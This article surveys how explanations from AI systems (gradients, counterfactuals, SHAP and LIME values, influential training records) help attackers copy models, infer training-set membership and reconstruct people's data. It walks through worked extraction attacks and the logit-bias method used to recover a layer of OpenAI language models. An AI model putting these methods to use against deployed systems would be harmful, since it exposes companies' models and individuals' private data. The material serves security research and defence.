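# Security risks of making AI decisions transparent

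## What is disclosed, to whom, and what an attacker wants

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving people information about how an AI system reaches its decisions. The information may go to the people it makes decisions about, its users, or those responsible for checking it. An explanation is any information about why a system gave an output, beyond the output itself, such as a list of reasons, a highlighted region of an X-ray, or a published formula. Explanations help people contest mistakes and find bias, but they can also help someone copy the system, extract private data from it, deceive it, or game it.

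### One loan decision

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on small loans. The model takes three facts about an applicant: yearly income (x₁) and existing debts (x₂), both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the current job (x₃). From these it computes a score,

f(x) = w·x + b = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1,

and the bank lends to anyone who scores zero or more. The three weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1 are the model's parameters, the numbers that training on past loans produced. An applicant who earns $20,000, owes $39,000 and has spent one year in her job scores 4 − 3.9 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.4. The bank refuses her.

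The bank could tell her only that it had refused the loan. It could also give her the score, which would show her that she came close. It could give reasons, such as that her debts lowered her score by 3.9 points, nearly as much as her income raised it. Or it could offer a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have received a different decision. With $2,000 more income, she would have scored exactly zero and got the loan. She would also have got it with $4,000 less debt.

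*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, sets out the usual terminology. Reasons and counterfactuals for one applicant are local explanations, while a global explanation describes how the model treats everybody. The bank here could give a global explanation by publishing its formula. A large neural network has no such short formula, so a global explanation of one is a summary or a simpler model that approximates it. Besides explanations, the bank could release its software's source code and the model's trained parameters.

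Each possible applicant is a point with three coordinates, and the points that score exactly zero form a flat surface, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 1. This surface is the decision boundary, where the model's decision changes. A counterfactual reveals a point on the boundary or just across it. The gradient is a list of how much the output changes when each input feature changes slightly. For the bank's model, the gradient at every point is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5). Anyone who sees one gradient therefore knows w and can calculate b from one applicant's features and score. In a neural network, the gradient varies from point to point, so the gradient at one input describes the model only near that input.

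### Code and parameters

The bank's program multiplies each of three facts by its own number, adds the products and a fourth number, and compares the total with zero. Someone who read the program without the four numbers would learn which facts count, but not how much they count, or even that debt counts against an applicant. A large model's code would reveal even less without the learned numbers, because it mostly describes how to combine millions or billions of them.

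X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking system several times since 2023, disclosing a different selection each time. *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Narayanan 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute) examines the first release. Learned models estimated how likely a user was to like, repost or reply to each post. A formula then multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results, so the last step was a linear score like the bank's. Twitter released the code for training the models but not the models themselves, which Narayanan thought it could not release without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore could not run the models to find out why a user was shown a particular post. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it changed them too often to keep them in the code.

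In January 2026 X released the code of a newer system, which relies on a model resembling its chatbot Grok. This time it withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that he had the code but not the model he needed to run it. In May X (2026) partly addressed that complaint by adding a small pre-trained version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes, that outsiders could use to run the ranking from end to end.

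*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a different kind of release, from August 2026, in which X published the code that affects a post's visibility and a tool that shows people any labels on their own account or posts that might limit their reach. The tool gives a local explanation, which is probably more useful than the code to someone who wants to know why one post reached few people.

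### Black-box and white-box access

Security researchers usually sort attackers by their access to the model. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the parameters. Anyone who fills in the bank's online form with invented applicants has black-box access. Someone with white-box access can see the parameters and compute with them, including finding the gradient at any point. The bank would give everyone white-box access by publishing its parameters, but not by publishing only its code.

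The two terms don't specify what explanations a service gives, which has caused confusion. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and points out that "black-box" can describe a service that returns only a yes or no, one that adds a counterfactual, or one that returns the full gradient. For a linear model like the bank's, the gradient reveals the weights, even though the parameters are officially secret. *SoK* therefore records what an attacker knows about the model separately from what the service returns. A claim that a system "resists black-box attacks" means very little unless it also specifies what the service returns.

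### Who receives explanations, and why

The refused applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what she could change. Applicants do not always get this information. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) recounts that in 2019 Apple's credit card business offered a woman one-twentieth of the credit limit it offered her husband. When she complained, staff reportedly swore that there was no discrimination and attributed the difference to "just the algorithm". They could not say what caused the gap, so she had nothing specific to dispute.

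Customers are the organisations and professionals who use a system to judge others. A model's output alone gives a doctor a poor basis for deciding whether to act on it. In the blog post *Is security through obscurity back?* (2019), a developer who had worked on a cancer detection model recalled that every physician asked why it had flagged a particular patient. Loan officers may be less curious. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an experiment in which an AI rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Roughly 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Participants who earned more when borrowers repaid were especially likely to skip the explanation, even more so when they had heard that it could involve race and gender. Relying on a lender's own staff to look for discrimination would therefore be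 unwise.

Auditors need to examine many decisions at once and often need more than explanations. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he would want to see the data X used for training, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased however carefully its makers design the rest. The public, including journalists and researchers, wants to hold the operator to account. Operators can give auditors information under a confidentiality agreement, but anything they disclose to the public also reaches attackers.

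Laws in some places also require companies to explain AI decisions, and by the end of the 2010s the drawbacks of doing so had begun to attract attention. In December 2019 the lawyer Andrew Burt named the problem in a Harvard Business Review article, *The AI Transparency Paradox*, which argued that generating more information about AI may bring real benefits but also create new risks. He warned that attackers can hack explanations, that additional information may make a system easier to attack, and that disclosures can expose a company to lawsuits or regulatory action. He advised organisations to think carefully about what information they generate about their systems and how they share and protect it.

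Burt's three risks are less alike than the phrase "transparency paradox" suggests. Hacking an explanation means changing what it shows. Pachl and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a CT scan so that the software highlights a different region while its diagnosis stays the same, which could mislead a radiologist about where to take a biopsy. Burt's second risk concerns what an accurate explanation gives away. Legal exposure is not a security risk, though a company may fear it, because an applicant who sues when a bank's reasons reveal discrimination is using the explanation for its intended purpose.

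### What an attacker may want

A rival lender may want a copy of the bank's model without the expense of collecting years of loan records. Building a copy from a model's responses to queries is called model extraction. An attacker can also use the copy to prepare an attack on the original, since he can study the copy in private as often as he likes.

Other attackers may want private data. They may use membership inference to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. At the bank, a positive answer would reveal that the person had once borrowed there. An attacker may also try to reconstruct the facts behind a decision, such as an applicant's income, from the explanation she received. This threat exists even if the model never trained on her record, as Oksuz and colleagues stress, so protecting the training data does not remove it.

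An attacker may also want to cause a wrong decision through evasion, which means changing an input so that a model misjudges it. The best-known cases involve images, which a model can misclassify after changes too small for a person to notice. At the bank, someone might doctor a scanned payslip so that the software reads the wrong income.

Finally, an applicant may want a better decision than she deserves. Suppose the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $4,000 less debt, and she moves $4,000 of debt into her brother's name until the money arrives. Her score rises to zero and the model computes it correctly, but she is no more likely to repay. This is called gaming, which means changing one's behaviour or data to get a better decision without improving what the decision is meant to measure. But an honest applicant, who would actually pay off the $4,000, needs the same information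 from the bank.

### How an explanation reaches an attacker

Oksuz and colleagues found five routes an attacker can take in the studies they compared. One is to ask the system for explanations as a user. The defences against the five routes have little in common.

| Route | What it would look like at the bank | Where a defence has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The website returns a counterfactual for every application the attacker submits | The content of explanations, and checks on who asks and how often |
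| Attacker-derived | The attacker trains a substitute model on the bank's decisions and computes explanations from the substitute | The decisions and scores as well as the explanations |
| Secondary disclosure | Another applicant's explanation leaks, or she posts it online | Storage, retention and sharing of explanations |
| Privileged access | Someone with internal access uses quantities from training or debugging | The permissions of staff and auditors |
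| Released global artifact | The bank publishes a simplified model of its lending rule | Privacy tests before publication, since the bank cannot recall it |

Switching explanations off closes the target-released route but may leave the attacker-derived route open. Query limits do little to prevent secondary disclosure, because an attacker can practise on a few applications of his own and then read someone else's report. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name three parties separately: the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject whose record it concerns, and the adversary. In many experiments the caller is also the adversary, but when a letter leaks, the caller may be an innocent applicant.

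### Measuring what the explanation adds

A successful attack on a system that explains itself does not prove that the explanations were to blame. The attacker might have succeeded anyway. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage due to an explanation as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M measures the success of attacker A, o is the ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what A already knows, and Q is the number of queries A may make. The first term is A's success with the explanation, and the second is A's success without it. Everything except e must stay the same in both terms.

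How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what the bank already reveals. The bank's model has four unknown numbers. If the bank reveals exact scores, an attacker can recover all four without an explanation by submitting four suitably different applications and solving four equations. If the bank also returns the gradient, he needs only one application, so the gradient saves him three queries. If the bank returned only yes or no, he would have to locate the boundary by trial and error, and the same gradient would save him far more queries.

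Few experiments make the comparison this cleanly, but an extraction attack by Yan and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, comes close. It trained copies of image classifiers with and without access to explanations. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A membership inference attack by Liu and colleagues is harder to interpret. It used explanations to choose which parts of an image to disturb, and it performed strongly. But a version that chose the parts without any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so some of the improvement came from the new procedure.

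The harm from disclosure depends on more than how much information a company gives away. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examined evasion by attackers who prepare inputs on a substitute model and hope the same inputs will fool the target. In tests of nine attacks across 181 models, attackers did better when the substitute and the target either both had defences against such inputs or both lacked them. A game-theoretic analysis of the results found that just knowing whether the target has defences can sometimes be enough to damage its security.

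## How explanations help someone copy a model

A rival needs only four exact scores to recover the bank's three weights and its constant. The first invented application has zero for everything, so its score of −1 is the constant. The second has an income of 1 ($10,000) and zeros elsewhere, and scores 1. The third has only a debt of 1 and scores −2, and the fourth has only one year in the job and scores −0.5. Subtracting the constant from the last three scores gives the weights, which are 2, −1 and 0.5. The same method recovers a linear model with d features in d + 1 queries.

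The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) traces these equation-solving attacks to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Many of the models they copied used logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. The conversion follows a fixed formula, so an attacker can reverse it and solve for the weights as before. For models with two possible answers, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which came to less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The cost depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a lender that spent years collecting loan records gets no extra protection from them.

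Tramèr and colleagues also tested the attack on two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits. On BigML's, they needed 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree for credit decisions. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of questions, so it can't be copied by solving equations. But BigML returned a confidence value with each answer, and most of the tree's endpoints had their own value, so the value usually showed which path an applicant had taken. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

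A copy can also make other attacks easier. Tramèr and colleagues considered an earlier attack that reconstructs people's faces from a face recognition model's answers. For a model trained on 40 people, reconstructing all 40 faces through the service would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first and attacking the copy took about 41,000. Other researchers used a commercial email filter's scores to copy it so they could get messages past it.

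Equation solving works only if the attacker knows the model's general form, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* reports that it takes one to four queries per parameter. This makes the attack practical against a credit model with a hundred parameters but infeasible against a language model with billions.

### Why yes-or-no answers cost more

If the bank returns only its decision, the rival can still find the boundary by searching for it. Suppose he enters no debt and no time in the job, and varies the income between zero and $100,000. The model approves loans at incomes of $5,000 or more. He tries $50,000, then $25,000, and keeps halving the range. After ten queries he knows the threshold to within about $100, which gives him one point on the boundary. The boundary is a flat surface in three dimensions, so he needs three points, which takes about thirty queries instead of four. He still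 can't work out the scores, because doubling all four parameters would double every score without changing any decision.

A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of information, whereas Amazon's service returned probabilities with sixteen significant digits. For linear models with two answers, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to locate the boundary between the answers precisely from decisions alone, roughly 50 times as many as with probabilities. A less exact method, which trained a copy and then asked about the inputs the copy was least sure of, reached 99% agreement with the original model using 827 queries. Models with more than two possible answers took about 100 times as many queries as with probabilities. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average, so many that an attacker might do better to pay for the service.

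### What a gradient adds

For the bank's model, one gradient is the complete list of weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, asked how much of this advantage survives in a neural network. They analysed a network with d inputs and a single layer of h hidden units:

f(x) = w₁·max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ·max(Aₕ·x, 0)

Each unit i computes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its list of weights Aᵢ. If the sum is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear formula and its gradient stays the same. When unit i switches, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ, the unit's contribution to the formula, or by its negative. An attacker who finds all h jumps has almost the whole network and can work out the remaining plus and minus signs from some ordinary outputs.

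With gradients, the attacker needs on the order of h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. An attacker without them needs at least on the order of dh queries, because the network has slightly more than dh parameters and each output supplies only one number. Gradients therefore reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor of d.

The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that the attacker can submit any input and get back the exact output and gradient. It also assumes that no hidden unit's list of weights is a linear combination of the others' lists, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

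For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, training a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network (a common design for images) reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On small colour photographs, the same design needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. When the attacker guessed the design wrongly and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little. The queries without gradients returned the network's full output, so gradients would probably have had a larger advantage over queries that returned only the chosen class.

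Gradients also help an attacker who has no suitable images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%. Miura and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, copied a photograph classifier without any real photographs. Gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, but even 2.5 million queries are hard to hide and could be expensive.

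### Why a counterfactual gives away the boundary

Few companies would send a customer a gradient. A counterfactual is a more realistic concern because ordinary people can use it. It shows the smallest change that would reverse the decision, so it gives the attacker a point at the model's decision boundary. The rival with only yes-or-no answers needed ten queries to find such a point.

A single letter can give someone enough information to copy a linear model. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant from the first section that she would have got the loan with $2,000 more income, $4,000 less debt, or 0.8 more years in her job. Each change must make up the same number of missing points. So $10,000 of income counts twice as much as $10,000 of debt and four times as much as a year in the job. With money measured in units of $10,000, the weights for income, debt and years in the job are therefore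 in the proportion 2 : −1 : 0.5. She can then work out the constant from any one of the three changes. She still doesn't know the scale of the real weights, but she can predict the bank's decision on every applicant without it.

A neural network's boundary curves, so an attacker needs more points to copy it than to copy a straight one. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies on both the inputs they submitted and the counterfactuals they got back. One of their targets used US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They measured fidelity, the share of people for whom the copy and the original gave the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy because two models can be right equally often while making different mistakes.

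| What the attacker knew about the training data | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| How all the attributes were distributed together | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| How each attribute was distributed on its own | 1,000 | about 93% |
| Nothing about the distribution | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| How all the attributes were distributed together, but with no counterfactuals | 8,059 | 81% |

Knowing the network's design made little difference. Asking for several different counterfactuals per query improved the copy, which creates a tradeoff because applicants also need a choice of options.

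The comparison in the last row somewhat overstates how much counterfactuals help an attacker. The copy trained without them predicted real incomes with 76% accuracy, about what it would have scored by always predicting $50,000 or less. A stronger conventional attack might have narrowed the gap. Still, a copy with 93% fidelity from 1,000 queries is a serious loss for a company that wants to keep its model private.

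Later attacks have produced exact copies rather than close ones. Oksuz and colleagues report that Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals, often with far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method. Otto and colleagues did the same for linear classifiers with few queries. These results depend on precise counterfactuals, and a service that returned only approximate ones would leak less.

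### Explanations that helped little

Two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a decision. An attacker can use these estimates to choose which features to vary next. In an earlier study, Oksuz and colleagues used this approach to closely copy a breast cancer classifier with 100 queries. But they can't say how many queries the explanations saved, because the equation-solving study they compared it with gave no query count for that dataset.

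The same attack failed on images. A single pixel means very little on its own, unlike an applicant's income, so a list of thousands of slightly important pixels did not help the attacker. Complicated decision trees were also difficult to copy, since the attacker needed a larger and more varied set of examples to reach all their branches.

Processing a gradient before releasing it can make it less useful to an attacker, but not reliably. Miura and colleagues found that two kinds of processed gradient helped them copy classifiers of clothing and house numbers but helped less with a classifier of more varied photographs. One of the two, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of an input to reduce noise. Milli and colleagues found it practically as useful to an attacker as the raw gradient.

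### Recovering a layer of a language model

Attackers can copy part of a commercial model without using explanations. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from information that the company's API gave to paying customers (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The scores come from the last layer, which computes

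z = W·g

where g is a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far, z is the list of scores, and W is a table of parameters with one row for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. One of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096.

Every possible z is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. With a vocabulary of three tokens and an h of two, each z is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because W has only two columns. Someone who collects enough outputs can see that they fill only two dimensions, and so learns h. Doing this for a real model means collecting slightly more than h outputs and counting how many are linearly independent. On a public model with an h of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048.

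The attacker can also recover W from the plane, but only multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, because many different pairs of columns span the same plane. More queries can't completely remove this ambiguity, because a model with a different W, and earlier layers that compensate for it, could give exactly the same outputs.

OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, for instance to stop the model from using a word. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to work out the scores of tokens outside the top five. Recovering the last layer cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for another, babbage. OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the results.

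For versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found h for $200 to $800 and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000. They did not extract it, and they kept h secret at OpenAI's request. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate for h of about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, using a method that cost less than $1,000. Their paper also noted that outsiders can use the same information to detect certain kinds of change to a model, which would be useful to an auditor.

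OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. All the options had drawbacks. Removing logit bias would have hurt researchers and developers who had legitimate uses for it. Forbidding customers to use logit bias and see probabilities in the same query would have made the attack about ten times as expensive but would not have stopped it, because an attacker can also learn the scores by watching which token comes first while changing the bias.

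One layer is a small part of a language model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers and no immediate practical harm from the theft of this one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) likewise describes earlier thefts from language models as limited to isolated components, such as prompts or the rule for choosing the next token. A competitor who wants a model's abilities rather than its parameters would do better with distillation, which means training their own model on the other model's answers or, if visible, its reasoning traces.

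### Defences against copying

The easiest defence is to keep raw gradients from the public. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) notes that ordinary users find feature-based explanations, including gradients, hard to understand. Customers therefore lose little without them, and a company can still give them to auditors. But in an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues cite, an attacker who computed explanations from his own substitute model still got part of the advantage that the real ones gave.

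Rounding scores is also easy, but it gives only limited protection. If the bank rounded its scores to two decimal places, each would be off by at most 0.005, and each weight the rival calculated would be off by at most 0.01. His copy would misjudge only applicants close to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than one based on decisions alone. Some decision trees became much harder to copy at three or four places, because rounding gave more of their endpoints the same confidence value.

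Adding noise to explanations has had mixed results. In one set of experiments that Oksuz and colleagues review, a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Ezzeddine and colleagues did better by generating counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that no single record has much influence on the result. These counterfactuals gave an attacker little advantage over having none, and they remained somewhat useful to users.

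Using differential privacy only to protect the training data would not protect the model from being copied. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method reveals nothing about the people in the data, but anyone could copy the resulting model.

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. A limit of a few thousand would have stopped the attacks that copied small neural networks from decisions alone, but no practical limit would protect the bank's four numbers. Monitoring for suspicious patterns can also fail. Aïvodji and colleagues chose their queries in advance instead of adapting them to the answers, so the queries could look like those of ordinary customers. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Companies can put a hidden mark in a model's behaviour that shows up in copies,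 but this helps only if the thief offers the copy to the public, and a rival lender would use it privately.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, instead give explanations that are true but narrower than the real rule. Their models are made of rules, each a list of conditions that together lead to a refusal. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old with a lower income that it refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also refuses older people with the same income.

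An explanation is faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that led to the refusal. The lender may add other conditions that the applicant also meets, up to a fixed number. A method called Faithful Defense picks the additions that make the explanation cover as few people in the lender's data as possible. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing further.

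Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense on three credit datasets, allowing the attacker 2,000 queries. On two of them, the attacker's copies were usually less faithful than when the lender stated its actual rules, and sometimes hardly better than copies made without any explanations. On the third, a set of loan applications, the benefit was less clear. The explanations were never wrong about whom the model would refuse, while LIME's explanations had a false positive rate of almost 20% on one dataset. But accurate explanations also help an attacker, who can put them straight into his copy. In some tests, Faithful Defense gave slightly less protection than LIME after the first 1,000 queries. Zhong and colleagues accept that nothing gives perfect protection against a large attack, and aim to make copying slower.

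The method also makes the explanation less useful to the applicant. Zhong and colleagues hope people will use the explanations to improve their situation, and they would have the lender mention that there may be other reasons for the refusal. But she wouldn't learn from that notice that one of the stated conditions may have made no difference. The 19-year-old could reasonably conclude that her age counted against her, wait until she was 21, and apply again with the same income, only for the lender to refuse her again.

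## How explanations reveal personal data

Besides harming the bank by helping attackers copy its model, explanations can harm the people whose data the bank holds. They can let an attacker infer whether a person's data was used to train the model (membership inference), or reveal the facts behind a decision.

Membership inference can tell an attacker something new about a person, even though he must already have the record he is asking about. Researchers often test attacks on a dataset of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals, which includes their age, race, test results and length of stay. An insurer who had most of a customer's hospital record but not her diagnosis could discover that she was diabetic by confirming that her record was in the training data.

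### How gradients reveal membership

Fitting a model to its training records tends to push the decision boundary away from them. The model's confidence is therefore often higher on those records than on new ones. When confidence is high, a slight change in an input feature hardly affects the output, so the gradient is small.

Suppose the bank turned its score into a probability p of repayment, as logistic regression does, and explained each decision with the gradient of that probability. The gradient would be p(1 − p) times the weights. For an applicant on the boundary, p is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25, 0.125). For an applicant whose p is 0.98, it is about (0.04, −0.02, 0.01).

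Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used this difference to infer membership. They measured the spread of an explanation's values, φ₁ to φₙ, around their average m:

V = (φ₁ − m)² + … + (φₙ − m)²

V is 0.28 for the applicant on the boundary and 0.002 for the other applicant. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if V is below a threshold. He can find a threshold by training his own model on similar data, because he knows which records he trained it on. Using three such models, Shokri and colleagues chose a threshold that worked almost as well as the best possible one.

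The attack would probably fail against the bank, whose model has too few parameters to memorise any applicant's record. An applicant with a p of 0.98 may just have a high income. The attack works best on models that overfit, meaning they do much better on their training records than on new ones.

Shokri and colleagues tested it on six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time.

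| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs in 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The models of diabetic patients and census incomes had hardly overfitted. The attack failed on photographs despite heavy overfitting, because the spread of the gradient varied greatly from one image to another. In tests on artificial data, gradients had almost no connection with membership when records had fewer than about 100 features, but a connection appeared at 1,000 to 10,000 features.

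Several other explanation methods that work backwards through the network leaked somewhat less than the plain gradient. SmoothGrad and LIME leaked nothing that the attacks could use. But SmoothGrad helps an attacker copy a model, so an explanation that protects the training data can still expose the model. The evidence on LIME is weaker. LIME is slow to compute, so Shokri and colleagues tested it only on small models from two datasets, and the gradient attack also failed on one of those datasets.

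Explanations may reveal little more if a service already shows how confident the model is. When Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with the model's probabilities and its error on each record, the attack did no better than with the most revealing of the three alone. Explanations matter more if the service otherwise returns only a decision. In experiments by Naretto and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, a simplified version of the model sometimes leaked more about membership than the original, so publishing one is not necessarily safer than answering queries.

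### Explanations that show training records

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a decision. Seeing similar past patients' records might help a doctor, but it exposes those patients' data.

An attacker can infer membership from these explanations without setting a threshold. A training record often strongly influences the model's decision about that same record, so the service may return the record when the attacker submits it. A returned record proves membership, so the attack produces no false positives. Shokri and colleagues tested this on models trained on about 2,000 records. When the service showed the five most influential records, the attack identified 63% of the diabetic patients' records, 21% of the census records and 24% of a set of dog and fish pictures.

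Unusual records were often more exposed. Pictures with birds made up 0.6% of the dog and fish set. When the service showed only the most influential picture, it exposed 64% of them, compared with 16% of all pictures. Among the diabetic patients, showing five records exposed every child under ten. Showing ten exposed 95% of Asian American patients and 74% of white patients. These groups were tiny, with about four young children in each training set, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

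Belonging to a small group did not always increase the risk. In the census data, showing ten records exposed 28% of white people, 19% of Black people, and only 1% of people under 20. Almost nobody under 20 earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict their incomes from a general rule without relying on individual records. People who don't fit the general rule are probably at greatest risk. Shokri and colleagues found this troubling because one purpose of explanations is to protect minorities from biased decisions.

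An attacker can also recover records they have never seen. Shokri and colleagues designed queries that the records they had already found would not influence, so that the service would show new ones. They recovered 1,790 of 1,800 dog and fish pictures, but under 5% of the patient and census records. The method can recover only about as many records as each record has features, which was 2,048 for the pictures and little more than 100 for the patient and census records.

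### What counterfactuals reveal

If training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, people in the training data should need larger changes to reverse a decision. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) used the distance between a person and her single counterfactual to infer whether she was a member of the training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

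On census incomes and diabetic patients, the attack's AUC was only 0.50 to 0.51. The best result was 0.68, on applications for home equity loans. When set to misclassify 1% of non-members as members, the attack correctly identified 5.1% of members. It succeeded only with the rule reversed, because members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. These counterfactuals were produced using a generative model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such models tend to generate points near their training data. A real attacker would need to find out beforehand which way the rule worked.

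Counterfactuals can make a larger difference with other kinds of data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on recordings of brain activity in which counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%.

Limiting how many counterfactuals each customer can request does not rule out an attack. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) inferred membership without using the model. They used a collection of other people's counterfactuals and only a small sample of similar records for comparison. The AUC reached 0.69 on a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, but only about 0.51 on 199,665 income records.

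Some methods build counterfactuals out of real training records. In the defendant dataset, each counterfactual from one such method exactly matched three training records on average. A match may not identify anyone, because the dataset has only eight features and many defendants have identical records. Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are riskier, but their highest AUC came from a method whose counterfactuals never matched a training record. Avoiding real records is therefore sensible, but it does not remove the risk.

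### Reconstructing a person's data from her explanation

Suppose the refused applicant posts the bank's letter online to ask for advice. She blacks out her income and debts but leaves the reasons showing that her income added 4 points to her score, her debts took away 3.9, and her time in the job added 0.5. Anyone who has worked out the bank's weights can divide each number by its weight and learn that she earns $20,000, owes $39,000 and has been in her job for a year. This works even though her record was never in the training data and the attacker never submitted it to the bank.

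Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, showed that this kind of exact reconstruction is possible for linear regression if the explanation gives exact Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Luo and colleagues attacked more complicated models, using explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker submits his own records to learn how the explanations depend on the features, then uses this to infer the features behind someone else's explanation. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the features that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover. Zhao and colleagues found that a map of the image regions that influenced a decision helps an attacker reconstruct the image.

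Limiting queries does little to protect the victim of such an attack, because she has shared her report or had it stolen. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data by encrypting them, restricting who can read them, and not keeping them longer than necessary.

Explanations might also reveal facts they don't include. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a classifier to guess people's race and sex from explanations of decisions about income, reoffending, law school and credit cards. They measured its success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the classifier's positive guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

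In the first test, the models used race and sex as inputs, and the attacker could see other people's explanations but could not choose the inputs. The attacker inferred race with an average F1 score of 0.92 and sex with 0.88. An earlier attack that used only the models' predictions had averaged about 0.85 and 0.79, so the explanations seem to have helped the attacker.

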